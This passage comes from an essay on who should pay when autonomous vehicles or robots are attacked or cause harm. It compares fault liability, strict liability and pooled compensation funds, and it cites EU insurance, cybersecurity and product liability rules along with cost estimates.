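The calculation is even less reliable if one attack could affect the whole fleet. Suppose the check would also prevent nine in ten attacks that cost $2 billion each. If the yearly probability of such an attack is one in 1,000, the check saves an average of $1.8 million a year, three times its cost. If the probability is one in 10,000, it saves $180,000, which is less than it costs. Nobody can tell from the available records which probability is closer to the truth.

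Courts can partly avoid the problem by asking whether a rule was broken. Widen notes that breaking the law can count as negligence in itself, while falling short of an industry standard is only evidence of it. If a regulation required a map check, the jury would not have to estimate *P*, but the regulator would have to decide whether the check was worth its cost.

### Robots without compulsory insurance

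Someone knocked over by a delivery robot may find it harder to get compensation than someone hit by a taxi. Under a 2021 amendment, the European Union's compulsory motor insurance covers land vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, and those heavier than 25 kilograms that can exceed 14 km/h. A delivery robot limited to walking pace falls outside these rules, though a member state can still require insurance for it. If the state doesn't, the victim may have no insurer to claim from, and the motor guarantee fund may not pay either.

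A person harmed by a defective robot can claim against its maker under the European Union's new product liability rules. If the maker is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and sometimes from a company that stores and ships the product. But a valid claim against a small firm with no insurance and few assets may be worth very little.

A&O Shearman reports that Germany's parliament has passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to examine compulsory insurance for representatives of foreign manufacturers, and a privately financed compensation fund. According to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the consumer federation told a hearing in April that any fund should not depend on state money. The chambers of industry and commerce warned that the draft product liability law's wide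 scope and weak protection for trade secrets could make products more expensive.

Workers beside a robot arm are often better protected than passers-by, because many countries have compulsory schemes that pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurance rules for robots in public places should be based on how much harm a machine can do as well as how fast it moves. A slow 200-pound mower with blades can be far more dangerous than a faster plastic toy. A commercial delivery fleet could probably afford a small standard premium, and harmless toys could be exempt.

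### Security duties that affect liability

Makers also have security duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Under UN Regulation 155, carmakers must have a system for finding and managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The European Union has required this for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply the regulation. The regulation sets no minimum success rate for defences against patched signs.

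The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots, takes effect on January 20, 2027. Where the risks call for it, the robots' control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a dangerous situation. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products but excludes cars that have their own cybersecurity rules. It has required makers to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 11, 2026, and its main duties, including security updates, begin on December 11, 2027.

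These duties can help a victim in court. The product liability directive does not itself require updates, but under it a breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. A maker that followed every rule can still be liable, because compliance does not prove that a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

### Comparing fault, strict liability and pooled funds

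A good system should compensate the victim, give the party best able to prevent harm a reason to do so, and keep useful machines affordable.

Fault liability is weakest at compensating victims. The pedestrian receives nothing if everyone took reasonable care, and even if someone was careless, a long trial may exhaust her savings. Fault liability gives companies a reason to take precautions a court would consider necessary, but much less reason to look for weaknesses nobody has reported. Its advantage is that a careful company does not pay for attacks it could not reasonably prevent, which keeps its costs down.

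Under strict liability, the company pays for attacks whether or not a jury could have estimated their probability, so it has a reason to make its own estimate, using test results and fleet data that no pedestrian has. It may also choose precautions that a court would not think of, such as routing around a confusing junction. But a defect requirement and a development-risk defence restore some uncertainty, because the victim may still lose after an expensive dispute about what the company could have known.

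Strict liability for ordinary attacks should be affordable. If a fleet of 3,000 taxis has a 10% chance each year of a $10 million accident, the average cost is $1 million a year, or about $333 per taxi. At 20 trips a day, that is less than five cents a trip. An insurer would add its own costs and a margin for uncertainty, but passengers could still easily afford the total.

A mass attack could cost more than the company owns. Suppose again that the yearly probability is one in 1,000, the loss is $2 billion and the map check costs $600,000. Preventing nine in ten such attacks would save society an average of $1.8 million a year, but a company with only $500 million to lose would save $450,000. If this were the only danger, the company would save money by leaving out the check, even though the check is worth having for society. If an attack then bankrupted the company, many victims would go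 unpaid.

A pooled fund is the best way to compensate people, because it can pay them when the attacker is unknown and the company has no money left. It can also spread a rare, enormous loss over many companies and years. But it does little to prevent attacks if every company pays the same levy, so Channon and Marson's proposal to reward better security is essential. The fund would have to test vehicles itself rather than rely on makers' claims.

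The best arrangement is probably for the vehicle's insurer to pay the pedestrian first, without requiring proof of fault or a defect. The insurer should then be able to recover the money from the maker, and a pool should cover losses above what private insurers can reasonably bear. Robots capable of serious harm should come under the same arrangement.

The hardest question is whether the maker should pay for an undiscoverable flaw. Channon and Marson cite a European expert group that recommended in 2019 denying the development-risk defence to producers that still control updates. Makers can reply that making them pay will not lead them to prevent attacks they cannot imagine, and that open-ended liability could keep useful products off the market. This objection is serious when a loss could bankrupt the maker, though a pool would limit that loss. It is weaker for smaller losses, because the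 maker can still prepare for unknown attacks with lower speeds and independent checks, and can spread the cost over its passengers, while a pedestrian can do neither.
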